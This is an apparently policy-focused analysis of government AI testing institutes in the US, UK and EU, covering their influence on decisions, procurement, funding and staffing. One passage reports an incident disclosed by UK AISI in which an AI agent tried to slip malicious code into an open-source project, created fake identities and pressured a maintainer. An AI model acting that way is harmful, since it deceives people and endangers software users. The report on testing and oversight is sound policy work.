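On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The models came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI's role in this decision as peripheral, though it should have been well placed to shape the outcome. CAISI belongs to the same department, and its staff include some of the strongest technical experts in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

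In this account, the outcome depended on a struggle between people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a former White House AI adviser, David Sacks. Politico named seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of whom worked at CAISI. Officials briefed CAISI's head, Chris Fall, on what the model could do, and his office seems to have tested it a few days before it went offline. He held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. But it was Wiles and Bessent who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

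CAISI was also on the margins when the administration first delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Influence is difficult to judge from outside. Transformer relies partly on anonymous sources, and a briefing can change a minister's mind without anyone saying so afterwards. Politicians may also have acted on legitimate concerns that no test could settle, such as relations with allies or the effect on American companies, and few people would want a testing body to decide those matters alone.

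Even on a charitable reading, the procedure was poor. No law required the officials to ask CAISI before they blocked a model, or to explain themselves if they disagreed with its results, so the officials involved could decide whether the tests mattered. This and the infrastructure agency's long wait for access to Mythos Preview that spring suggest that the US had no fixed process for connecting its experts with the people making decisions.

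### Would a law make officials listen?

No law sets out CAISI's tasks, so the administration was able to rename it in 2025 and give it a mission more focused on national security and American competitiveness. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

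The bill closest to fixing this, the AI Security and Innovation Act, went through a committee of the House of Representatives at the end of June. It would write CAISI's existing tasks into law and modestly raise its funding. It also asks for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more powers. The bill would make it harder for a president to abolish or weaken the centre, and a more secure job might attract better candidates. But the bill would not require anyone to read CAISI's results before acting.

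A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act by representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would move CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private organisations to audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. By July a dispute over how far the draft should override state AI laws had left it with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. According to Transformer, the part on CAISI might return after the November elections.

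Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and that goal can conflict with warning people about a popular product. The Energy Department has national security resources and already works with AI companies on supercomputing. But Commerce is the department that blocked Mythos and Fable, so moving CAISI would put its testers further from the officials who have actually used legal power over a model.

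A simpler change would address the June episode more directly. Congress could require the Commerce Department to get a short written assessment from CAISI before it restricts a model. The department could still overrule CAISI but would have to record its reasons. This need not delay an emergency response much, since CAISI appears to have tested the model in the June episode before the government acted.

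### Why ministers listen to the British institute

UK AISI can't order a developer to do anything either, but it seems to have more influence, partly because of how it began. In 2023 the British government created the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Rishi Sunak personally helped to recruit the first experts, according to Bitkom. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It therefore started with a prime minister who had asked for its advice, while CAISI has had to win the attention of an administration that inherited it.

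UK AISI kept its link to the top of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. The institute also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped with Zero Energy and issued the public warning. Testing and warning are separate jobs, but one body is clearly responsible for each, so dividing them does no obvious harm.

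An arrangement that depends on individuals can end quickly. Leung stepped back from both full-time posts at the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and the government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister later. Two months after she left those posts, Andy Burnham read parts of the institute's letter aloud to a parliamentary committee. This suggests that the connection didn't depend on her alone, though one letter is weak evidence.

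The institute's place in government has become less clear since Burnham took office in July 2026 and reorganised several departments. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, discuss UK AISI as one of the assets available to the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. That makes this department its most likely new parent, though they don't say so outright. The September announcement about Leung came from the Cabinet Office, the prime minister and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and doesn't name a parent department.

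If UK AISI does now belong to the business department, it faces the conflict that worries American lawmakers. A department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain may not welcome a report that embarrasses one of them. UK AISI and CAISI would then both sit inside business departments, and neither has power over developers, so something else would have to explain their difference in influence. That could be prime ministers' interest or money. By Transformer's count, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

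### When is it worth having several testers?

A second tester is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two testers each miss a dangerous capability 20% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If half of each tester's failures come from a shared blind spot, for example because they use the same benchmark, both will miss it about 11% of the time. Copying another institute's tests therefore provides much less protection than designing new ones.

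Adding testers also makes false alarms more common. If two testers each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will flag 19%. Somebody then has to compare the evidence and decide, so a government that adds testers without choosing who does this may just get more disputes.

OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. This suggests that the developers would have missed useful warnings if they had dealt only with their own government. CAISI's tests weren't necessarily worse, since it may have told the companies about other vulnerabilities in private.

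Testing bodies also need someone to check their own work. According to Wählisch, in the most serious incident that UK AISI disclosed in August, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, software that anyone can inspect and improve. The agent created fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers. UK AISI's own staff discovered the incident. A less scrupulous institute could have kept quiet, so Wählisch is right to want an independent review of serious incidents in Germany.

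Specialist knowledge is another reason to involve several bodies. A cyber agency knows how attackers get into networks but may know little about pathogens or nuclear materials. France's four-part institute and Germany's use of BSI both draw on expertise that a new organisation would need years to build. One body can still run the test and borrow specialists from others, as UK AISI did with the National Cyber Security Centre, so the developer needs only one contact.

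The strongest argument for having more than one tester is that a government can less easily silence an institute in another country than a second office in its own capital. While the US administration was removing CAISI's head and stopping its publications, UK AISI continued to test American models and publish its findings. It was the only body outside the US with early access to the Mythos models, according to Cavanaugh and Singer.

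Germany benefits from this, but only as far as its partners are willing to share. Fox and Leicht add that foreign institutes will pass on sensitive findings only if someone in Berlin can understand them and knows what to do next. Using other countries' results therefore requires some duplication. A German team that repeats a British test learns how to judge the next British warning, even if it finds nothing new.

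## Can a government buy computing power and testing services quickly enough?

A government body that tests AI has to buy much of what it needs, including computing power, secure rooms and the time of outside experts. UK AISI has often done this quickly, in several cases having a supplier within a month of the deadline for bids, even though British departments under the same national purchasing rules have run technology programmes years late. The EU AI Office took about five months over a similar step. CAISI's more basic problem is that its budget is too small to buy much.

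### How officials choose a supplier

Officials first write a specification of what they want. They advertise it, give suppliers time to bid, score the bids against criteria published in advance, and name a winner. In Britain they must usually wait at least eight working days before signing, so that a losing bidder who suspects unfair treatment can object. If the bidder goes to court in that time, the government generally can't sign until the case ends or the court allows it.

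The criteria for choosing a supplier matter. In July 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) placed a £5 million contract for research and evaluations supporting UK AISI. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and wider benefits to society for 10%, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025).

Suppose an expensive specialist scores 90 out of 100 for quality, 60 for price and 50 for social benefits, while a cheaper generalist scores 70, 100 and 70. Under DSIT's weights, the specialist wins 80 to 76. With quality and price weighted at 45% each, the generalist would win 83.5 to 72.5.

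Published criteria make it harder for an official to steer work to a friend. Competition tends to lower prices, and the paperwork lets auditors check what happened. All of this is useful in AI testing, where there are few specialists and officials probably know many of the bidders.

The drawback is that officials can't easily change what they've asked for. If they alter the specification halfway through the procurement, they may have to start again, because a company that ignored the first version might have bid for the second. The same applies after signing if a change is big enough to amount to a new contract.

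### Buying quickly and getting stuck

The National Programme for IT in the English health service shows that officials can buy quickly and still end up with a rigid arrangement. The government launched it in 2002, mainly to give hospitals and surgeries electronic patient records. Officials divided England into five regions and ran a competition that took about a year. By early 2004 they had signed contracts with four companies, each lasting around ten years and worth roughly £1 billion per region. The government would pay only for systems that worked, which was supposed to protect taxpayers.

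But hospitals already had their own systems and ways of working, and many had little say before the government signed the contracts. Adapting a standard product to all of them took far longer than planned, and every change of direction meant negotiating with a supplier that held a regional monopoly. Accenture agreed to leave in 2006. Talks with Fujitsu about new terms collapsed in 2008, and the two sides were still in dispute over money five years later. British auditors judged in 2011 that the £2.7 billion spent so far on care records systems was not value for money, and the government announced later that year that it would dismantle the programme. Some parts worked, including a system for storing X-rays digitally.

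Paying on delivery limited the government's losses on unfinished software, but it didn't help hospitals that had waited years for a system and then lost the company building it.

Auditors found related problems in five other programmes, including Universal Credit and a new radio network for the emergency services. The National Audit Office's *Government’s approach to technology suppliers* (2025) puts their combined cost increases at over £3 billion, or 26%, and their combined delays at 29 years. These totals look less severe when broken down. The emergency network accounts for more than half of the extra cost, and much of the £912 million increase at Universal Credit reflects inflation. The 29 years is the sum of five delays of three to eight years each. The auditors also say the approach to suppliers was only one factor in these results.

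Their account of how the trouble starts is more convincing than the totals. A construction company can design a bridge after winning the contract, but a department buying new software has to do much of the design first, because only the department knows what its existing systems do. Under pressure to move fast, officials often sign before doing this work, then discover problems too basic to fix by amending the contract.

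Departments often make digital purchases without timely advice from the technical experts who could warn them of problems. Purchasing teams lead most of these purchases, and several departments' technology chiefs told the auditors that colleagues consulted them late or not at all. Purchasing teams sometimes removed technical requirements to save money, which left the department with systems that were harder to maintain. The government spends at least £14 billion a year on digital purchases, yet only 15 people in its central purchasing network manage relations with the 19 largest digital suppliers.

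### Does the law cause the rigidity?

Officials may have more freedom than they use. Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, argues in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* that sensible laws become more rigid as they pass down through an organisation. Her example is a federal law on computer security that offers some 300 protective measures. A software team is supposed to choose the ones that suit its project, but she writes that teams routinely have to apply all 300.

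A team picks the security measures its software needs and asks its manager to approve the plan. Everyone above the manager must also approve it, and most of them can't judge which measures matter. If attackers later break in, anyone who approved a shorter list will have to explain why. Nobody will get into trouble for insisting on the full list of measures, so a single cautious official is enough to impose it. The extra work adds months or even years, and takes time away from testing whether the software is secure.

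The Procurement Act 2023 lets officials talk to suppliers before writing a specification, but the British auditors also found that purchasing teams can be reluctant to let technical staff do so. The auditors expect the Act to change little in practice without detailed guidance and a change of culture.

The National Programme for IT fits Pahlka's argument less well. Ministers and senior officials wanted large contracts quickly and got them, so cautious junior officials were not the main problem. The rigidity came from how much the government committed to at the start. Pahlka also relies on well-chosen cases and doesn't count how often the hardening happens. Much of the essay predicts the effects of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor revoked before it had been fully tested.

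Sanchez-Graells, a law professor who specialises in procurement, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the auditors' report. In *Learning digital procurement's hard lessons*, he argues that the British government should buy AI more slowly until it has enough skilled people, because mistakes made now will be very expensive to undo. He agrees with Pahlka that skills are short but disagrees about what to do in the meantime.

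He is probably right about large systems that thousands of officials and citizens will depend on, but the argument is weaker for a testing body. If UK AISI commissions a poor test, it can throw the test away and lose some money and a few months, but new models will reach the public without the test if it waits until it can buy perfectly.

### What testing bodies have bought, and how fast

In 2024 UK AISI wanted far more evaluations than its staff could write, so it looked for a company to run a fund that would pay outsiders to write them. Bids closed on 9 October, and the winner's £2.3 million contract began on 21 October (DSIT, 2025). That autumn the institute also hired Faculty, a British AI company, to map how attackers might get around the safeguards on commercial models (DSIT, 2024). Bids for a later contract to monitor the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure closed on 5 December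 2025 (DSIT, *CNI Monitoring*, 2026), and work started one month later (DSIT, 2026).

The EU AI Office bought on a larger scale, through one tender worth €9.08 million (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). The tender notice splits the work into six contracts (European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Five cover different risks, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, and the sixth covers software and cloud computing for running tests. Bids were due on 25 August 2025 (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025). In February 2026, the American nonprofit FAR.AI announced that it had won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026).

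For comparison, the last row of the table shows an ordinary Commission contract for consumer protection work, taken from a notice by the European Commission (2025).

| Purchase | Value | Bids due | Winner chosen or announced | Days between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: attacks on safeguards | £298,630 | 16 September 2024 | 16 October 2024 | 30 | DSIT |
| UK AISI: fund for new evaluations | £2.3 million | 9 October 2024 | 21 October 2024 | 12 | DSIT |
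| UK AISI: infrastructure risks | £348,959 | 5 December 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 14 | DSIT |
| EU AI Office: CBRN threats | Part of €9.08 million | 25 August 2025 | 2 February 2026 | 161 | FAR.AI |
| European Commission: consumer protection | €6 million | 8 October 2025 | 11 May 2026 | 215 | European Commission |

The British purchases were quick partly because UK AISI used a "dynamic purchasing system", in which suppliers show in advance that they meet the basic conditions and a buyer then holds a small competition among them. The £5 million contract still drew 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, and DSIT chose Rethink Priorities, a research group.

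The table leaves out the time officials spent writing each specification and waiting for bids, so the full purchases took longer than it shows. The comparison is also a little unfair to the EU AI Office, which was choosing suppliers for six contracts at once, covering three years of work. Five months may even be quick by the Commission's standards.

CAISI can buy specialist tests, but it is harder to say how quickly. It had hired SecureBio, a group that tests whether AI could help someone create a biological weapon, before SecureBio joined FAR.AI's winning team in Europe, according to SecureBio (2026). Two governments therefore rely partly on the same people and may share those people's blind spots.

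### Computers and secure rooms

Britain has also bought computing power quickly. In late 2023, the government confirmed funding for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. The builders had installed the first part by early 2024 and had the whole machine running by mid-2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. In an official evaluation, the consultancy London Economics called the wider programme's speed "remarkable", according to Salmon (2026) in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*.

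Isambard-AI and its sister machine in Cambridge serve researchers and companies generally, so they show what the British state can buy but don't tell us how much computing power UK AISI can use on a given day. The London Economics evaluation found enough capacity during the period it studied, but also signs that demand was nearing the limit. Isambard-AI also fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers in one year.

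The next purchase has been slower. In spring 2025, DSIT asked companies for ideas about expanding the programme, according to Find a Tender, the government's website for large contracts. It published a first notice for extra cloud computing that September (DSIT, *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute*, 2025). In a February 2026 notice, DSIT valued the contract at £250 million, said it hoped to start on 23 June, and was still asking suppliers whether its plan was feasible. Even on that timetable, the purchase would take nine months from the first notice and more than a year from the first consultation.

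Testing bodies often need less computing power than this suggests. When a model runs on its developer's machines, testers can pay only for what they use, which is why model usage for Zero Energy cost so little. But costs rise when testers give a model more attempts or more reasoning time. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

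A testing body needs its own machines if it wants to study a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so the machines must be extremely secure. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough. Meta used 16,000 to train one of its 2024 models.

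Securing even that small cluster against a foreign government would be difficult. The federation's proposal cites researchers who think no existing data centre is safe enough. If they are right, officials can't buy a secure one ready-made. The proposal estimates that construction would begin only 12 to 18 months into the project and that setting up an expanded CAISI would cost $155–275 million. These are rough figures for an institution that doesn't exist yet, but the proposal sensibly recommends starting the secure site early and borrowing classified computers from the Energy Department's laboratories in the meantime.

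### How much CAISI can afford

A third of CAISI's budget of about $15 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 came from a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. IFP notes that CAISI received the loan for a narrower purpose, before it had its present name and tasks. Without the loan or an increase from Congress, the budget would fall by a third.

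IFP's plan for a larger CAISI sets aside an amount equal to 10% of staff and overhead costs for outside contracts and 8% for computing. Dividing a $15 million budget in the same proportions would give CAISI about $1.3 million a year for contracts and $1 million for computing. A single UK AISI contract, with Rethink Priorities, was worth £5 million.

Several people have proposed giving CAISI more:

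| Proposal | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| Federation of American Scientists, running costs | $67–155 million |
| IFP, for all the tasks the government has set | $84 million |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million |

The lowest figure is partly the result of a House rule. According to Transformer, members of Congress tried to put a larger sum into the AI Security and Innovation Act, but the rule limited them to $20 million, a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. Passing either bill would not by itself fund CAISI, because Congress authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another.

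The administration could give CAISI more money without waiting for Congress, so CAISI's small budget is partly the Commerce Department's choice. IFP points out that NIST, which is part of the department, has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and its leaders can reallocate roughly 70% of it. The department also has a fund for one-off investments, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could pay CAISI to run evaluations for them. IFP considers that income too small to support even a limited CAISI, but the first two sources could.

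### What a nine-month purchase costs in AI testing

Suppose a testing body needs a new cyber test just after a frontier model has come out. It could hold a nine-month full tender, or order the work in one month from a supplier already under contract. Either way, the supplier then needs five months to build the test, the time UK AISI and SpecterOps took to build Zero Energy.

| Illustration | Full tender | Order under an existing contract |
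|---|---|---|
| Time until the test is ready | 14 months | 6 months |
| New models by then, if one comes out every three months | 4 | 2 |
| New models by then, if one comes out every two months | 7 | 3 |
| Growth in cyber capabilities, doubling every 4.7 months | About 8 times | About 2.4 times |

Developers would release three or four new models during the nine-month tender alone. The body would then receive a test it had specified for a model that was already several generations old.

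Even with the quick route, models improve while the supplier builds the test. A sensible buyer would therefore order a test somewhat too hard for today's best model, although UK AISI tried this with Zero Energy and still fell behind.

Delay also matters less for some purchases than for others. A secure room or a computer that arrives nine months late can still be used to test every later model, though the computer will be slightly dated. Delay is most risky for purchases whose specifications describe a particular test. A testing body can avoid much of this risk by buying a supplier's time and deciding later how to use it.

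In December 2024, UK AISI signed a two-year, £3 million contract with the consultancy Frontier Economics that lets it order research in separate pieces as new questions come up (Contracts Finder, a government contracts website, 2025). The EU AI Office's contracts include on-demand evaluations and regular briefings on new models. If the office uses these services well, it will not have to repeat the five-month wait.

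### Should a testing body build its own tests?

A government body that outsources everything can lose the ability to judge its suppliers. Pahlka says that American agencies now lack digital skills partly because federal policy was long to outsource wherever possible. The British auditors likewise blame many failures on departments that could not act as an "intelligent client", a customer who understands the work well enough to specify it and judge the result.

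For AI testing the danger is greater, because a supplier that fails to draw out a model's full capabilities will make it seem safe. Someone at the testing body has to be able to notice that, which is a good reason to keep the core work in-house and buy narrow expertise, as UK AISI did for Zero Energy.

Free software can reduce what anyone has to build or buy. UK AISI wrote a testing program called Inspect that anyone can use and change, so other institutes don't have to write and maintain their own. The tester supplies the tasks, chooses which tools the model may use and sets the scoring rules. Inspect then runs the tasks, records what the model did and calculates the results.

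Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Adoption by outsiders who had other choices is better evidence of its standing than DSIT's description of its own tool as "an international reference point". New institutes such as AISI Deutschland could start using it at once, without a tender.

A government that uses Inspect still needs difficult tasks that developers haven't seen, experts who can interpret the results, and computers to run the tests. The EU AI Office is paying for private evaluations to get such tasks. A scoring error in Inspect could also mislead several governments at once.

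In late 2026, AI companies themselves began to bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access much like that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

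Reports from evaluators who work inside a company for months are a useful supplement to a government's own testing, and they seem to come free and without purchasing rules. The evaluators may also notice things that a visitor with four days' access would miss. But they can examine only what the company agrees to, and they don't have to answer a government's urgent questions. A testing body still needs staff who can tell whether the evaluators looked in the right places.

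The arrangement could also make testing services harder to buy. Few organisations can do this work, and the evaluator a government wants to hire may already be busy inside the company the government wants to examine, or may want to keep its relationship with that company.

### Faster routes and their risks

The quickest lawful route is a direct award, in which officials choose a supplier without a competition. UK AISI used one for cyber evaluation and advice, spending £293,151 between February and April 2024 (Contracts Finder, 2024). As a new institute with urgent work and no supplier list, it had a reasonable case for skipping a competition.

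The case for skipping competition is weaker when an existing supplier is continuing its work. In June 2026 DSIT gave Avella Security a short-term contract to continue its security and project support at UK AISI, saying that the work could not be interrupted. DSIT (2026) lists a public notice on 16 June and the award six days later, with no competition. Changing security staff during sensitive work is risky, so the decision may well have been right. But officials normally know when a contract is due to end, and if they leave the replacement too late, the current supplier gets the work by default.

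UK AISI needed an organisation to recruit and pay authors for the International AI Safety Report, a regular review by independent scientists. DSIT announced its plan in *International Resource* (2025) on 23 April 2025. On 19 May it published the award to Mila, the Canadian institute that had helped produce the earlier editions. The notice period of almost four weeks gave any rival time to come forward, with little delay to the project.

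Supplier lists carry less risk of favouritism because companies still compete, but they work as a safeguard only if outsiders can see how contracts were awarded. DSIT's notice for the £2.3 million evaluation fund is dated 9 October 2025, almost a year after the award and six months after the contract had ended. A competitor who learned of the award from that notice could no longer do anything useful about it, though the delay doesn't suggest that anyone behaved improperly.

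Fast buying can also waste money. DSIT first estimated the Rethink Priorities contract at £2.5 million and signed it for twice that. The institute may have decided that it needed more work, which is plausible for 2025, but a doubling deserves a public explanation. A testing body that buys a consultant's time under a flexible contract could also start with only a vague idea of what it wants. The National Audit Office found that some programmes used flexible methods as a reason to do this.

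Annual budgets may add to the waste. The evaluation fund, the Faculty study and a £1.875 million contract with the consultancy Capgemini all ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the British financial year. Contracts Finder (2025) shows that Capgemini's contract had begun only on 19 December and UK AISI wanted a partner with "flexibility and pace". Three short contracts ending on the same day may mean that officials were using up money before they lost it. If so, letting the institute carry some funds into the next year would probably improve its buying more than changing the purchasing rules again.

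Cavanaugh and Camilleri want a national accreditation body to certify British testing firms, which would give departments a ready list of suppliers. That would speed up buying, but it could shut out newcomers, especially if UK AISI helped to write the requirements and had already trained some of the firms. The list would have to stay open to new applicants, and the requirements would need frequent revision as models change.

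In the US, the EPIC Act, a proposed bill, would create a charitable foundation to support NIST, which could fund fellowships and partnerships more freely than a government office can. IFP supports the idea. However, some of the most likely industry donors are companies whose models CAISI tests. The foundation could accept their money for training but refuse it for evaluations of their own products.

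## Can governments hire and keep people who can test AI?

A testing body that buys specialist work still needs its own staff to judge that work, and governments have trouble hiring technical staff of any kind. DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025) reports that half of the British civil service's recruitment campaigns for digital and data jobs failed in 2024, up from 22% in 2019. UK AISI has used special rules on hiring and pay to attract researchers from leading AI companies, but the evidence that it can keep them is weaker.

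### A shortage that began before AI testing

DSIT blames the failed campaigns mainly on pay. A cyber specialist in the civil service earned about £23,000 (35%) less than one in the private sector, and a technical architect £30,000 (36%) less. But the gap for software developers was only £5,000 (10%), so pay is probably not the whole explanation. About 45% of the civil service leaders who answered DSIT's survey thought career paths were poorly defined.

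Limits on staff numbers made things worse. A department that cannot add a permanent post can often hire a contractor instead, at about three times the annual cost. Contractors made up 18% of the public sector's digital workforce but about 40% of its cost. When they leave, they take what they have learned with them.

The shortage is mostly of technical skills. The share of central government staff in digital jobs doubled between 2021 and early 2025, to about 6%. But in these jobs the civil service has only two technical people for every non-technical one, compared with four at high-performing companies.

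Germany's final report on its online services programme also describes scarce and overloaded specialists, but gives no figures to compare with the British ones. In Australia, 71% of government agencies reported critical shortages of digital skills, according to the Australian Government's *APS Digital Workforce Insights Report 2025* (2025). Four in five named special agreements with individual employees as their main remedy. Yet only 11% of digital staff who wanted to leave were seeking higher pay. Pay may still be important, since the survey did not cover people who had turned down government jobs because of the salary.

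### A unit that could not spend its budget

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence builds AI tools for British civil servants. It makes a good comparison with UK AISI because the government founded both in November 2023 and both belonged to DSIT in 2025. In the year to March 2025 the incubator spent £5 million of its £12 million budget, and DSIT attributed the underspend mainly to slow recruitment. By June it had 46 employees, fewer than the 70 ministers had promised, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times.

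Nearly 250 people had applied for recently advertised jobs there. Many may have lacked the right skills, but a shortage of applicants was evidently not the only difficulty. DSIT denied that the unit had hiring problems and said that finding the best people takes time. This is hard to reconcile with its own explanation for the unspent money.

The average salary at the incubator was £67,300, almost twice the civil service median. At UK AISI, that would be a junior technical salary. The institute also had a faster hiring process, so this comparison can't separate the effects of pay and hiring speed on its success.

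### How UK AISI hires without an open competition

British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this, and one of its commissioners chairs the competition for each of the most senior jobs.

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the commission make exceptions to recruitment on merit where the needs of the civil service justify them. Departments can approve most exceptions themselves, but they need the commission's consent for a fixed term of more than two years or a salary at or above the minimum for a director. That minimum was £97,000 when the commission's interim head explained the rules (Owen, in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*). A department therefore needs the commission's consent to hire an AI researcher by exception on £105,000, even if the researcher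 manages nobody.

Asking for approval one person at a time suited neither UK AISI nor its candidates. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The institute raised the problem with the commission in 2024, and together they tried out "class approvals" in place of individual ones.

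UK AISI and its department explain to the commission why they need people quickly and can't find them elsewhere in government. The commission then approves a set number of appointments to a type of role, before anyone knows who will fill them, and sets conditions on how UK AISI must assess candidates. Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and sit two to four interviews. UK AISI can make offers to candidates who pass without going back to the commission. It must report on the people it appoints, and the commission publishes a list of the best-paid every six months.

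The commission first set a low limit on appointments and raised it once UK AISI had strengthened its assessments and reporting. It has since extended the method to other organisations. Starting small was sensible because the commission could have stopped the experiment before it did much damage.

UK AISI has used the arrangement heavily. It made 15 of the 33 appointments listed in the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), with dates from April to October 2025. The 15 include the heads of testing and alignment, several software engineers and a chief information security officer. The list excludes lower-paid recruits and people whose names the government keeps confidential.

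The commission was judging its own scheme when it presented all this as a success. It doesn't report how long UK AISI now takes to hire someone, but with up to four interviews and a criminal record check, the process seems likely to take more than a week.

### Pay at UK AISI and at AI companies

UK AISI pays technical staff an ordinary civil service salary and adds a "technical allowance". These are the rates in the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers:

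| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

Most offers fall within this range. The government also pays a pension contribution worth 28.97% of the base salary, which excludes the allowance. At the top level, the contribution is about £21,600 a year.

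This pay is competitive with most British employers. DSIT's figures imply that a cyber specialist in the private sector earned about £66,000, close to the institute's lowest technical offer. Without the allowance, a recruit on that offer would get less than £40,000.

UK AISI's pay is not competitive with that of the companies whose models it tests. According to Fudzilla, software engineers at OpenAI started on about $238,000 in September 2025 and could earn up to $1.34 million, while Meta paid up to $3.7 million. UK AISI's top salary was worth about $195,000 at the time. The company figures are probably for American jobs, and pay may have changed since then, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain.

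UK AISI therefore has to attract people who will accept lower pay. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming one of the institute's first research leaders. The first reason he gives in *Why I joined AISI* is that coordination is important and under-resourced. In its advertisement, the institute promises freedom from product pressure, chances to publish, and early access to unreleased models from several developers. No AI company can offer that access, because its rivals won't hand over their models. If developers stopped giving UK AISI early access, it would find both recruiting and testing harder.

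### Do the specialists stay?

Several of the people who built UK AISI have left or changed roles. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of its founders, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). The institute announced Irving's appointment in February 2024 (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, 2024), but its careers page now lists him as its former chief scientist. It also lists Yarin Gal, an academic, as its former research director. Jade Leung moved from chief technology officer to vice-chair because of what the Cabinet Office called personal circumstances.

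These departures don't show the overall staff turnover rate, and leaders may move more often than the engineers who run the tests. The AI Security Institute's job board had eight listings in October 2026, few for a body with over 100 technical staff. But at least four were general invitations to express interest, including one for a research director, and each could cover any number of vacancies.

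Short stays can be worthwhile, because a researcher who designs a good test in two years leaves the test behind. But the institute has to replace people constantly. If its 100 technical staff stay for two years on average, it must hire 50 people a year to remain the same size, or 25 if they stay for four. By comparison, DSIT reports that 6–15% of digital staff in the civil service leave each year, which implies average stays of roughly 7 to 17 years.

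All 15 well-paid recruits on the commission's 2025 list had 24-month terms. Most of those terms will probably end between spring and autumn 2027 unless UK AISI extends them or makes the jobs permanent, both of which the rules allow.

According to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions Forms*, the regulator can agree to a longer term, and a separate exception covers making temporary recruits permanent. UK AISI should decide well before 2027 whether to use either option, because specialists will start looking for other jobs before their contracts run out.

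Exhaustion may also drive people away. According to 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가*, a Korean newspaper article based on Financial Times reporting, several UK AISI employees had taken leave or sought professional counselling because of psychological strain. Four people familiar with the matter linked this partly to intense testing before new models came out, and partly to how quickly the technology was spreading and improving. Those affected may be a small share of the staff, but higher pay would do little for someone worn out by repeated four-day tests, whereas a larger team would let people take turns.

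### Vetting and nationality

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. This split makes sense because AI specialists come from many countries, while Britain has plenty of capable administrators.

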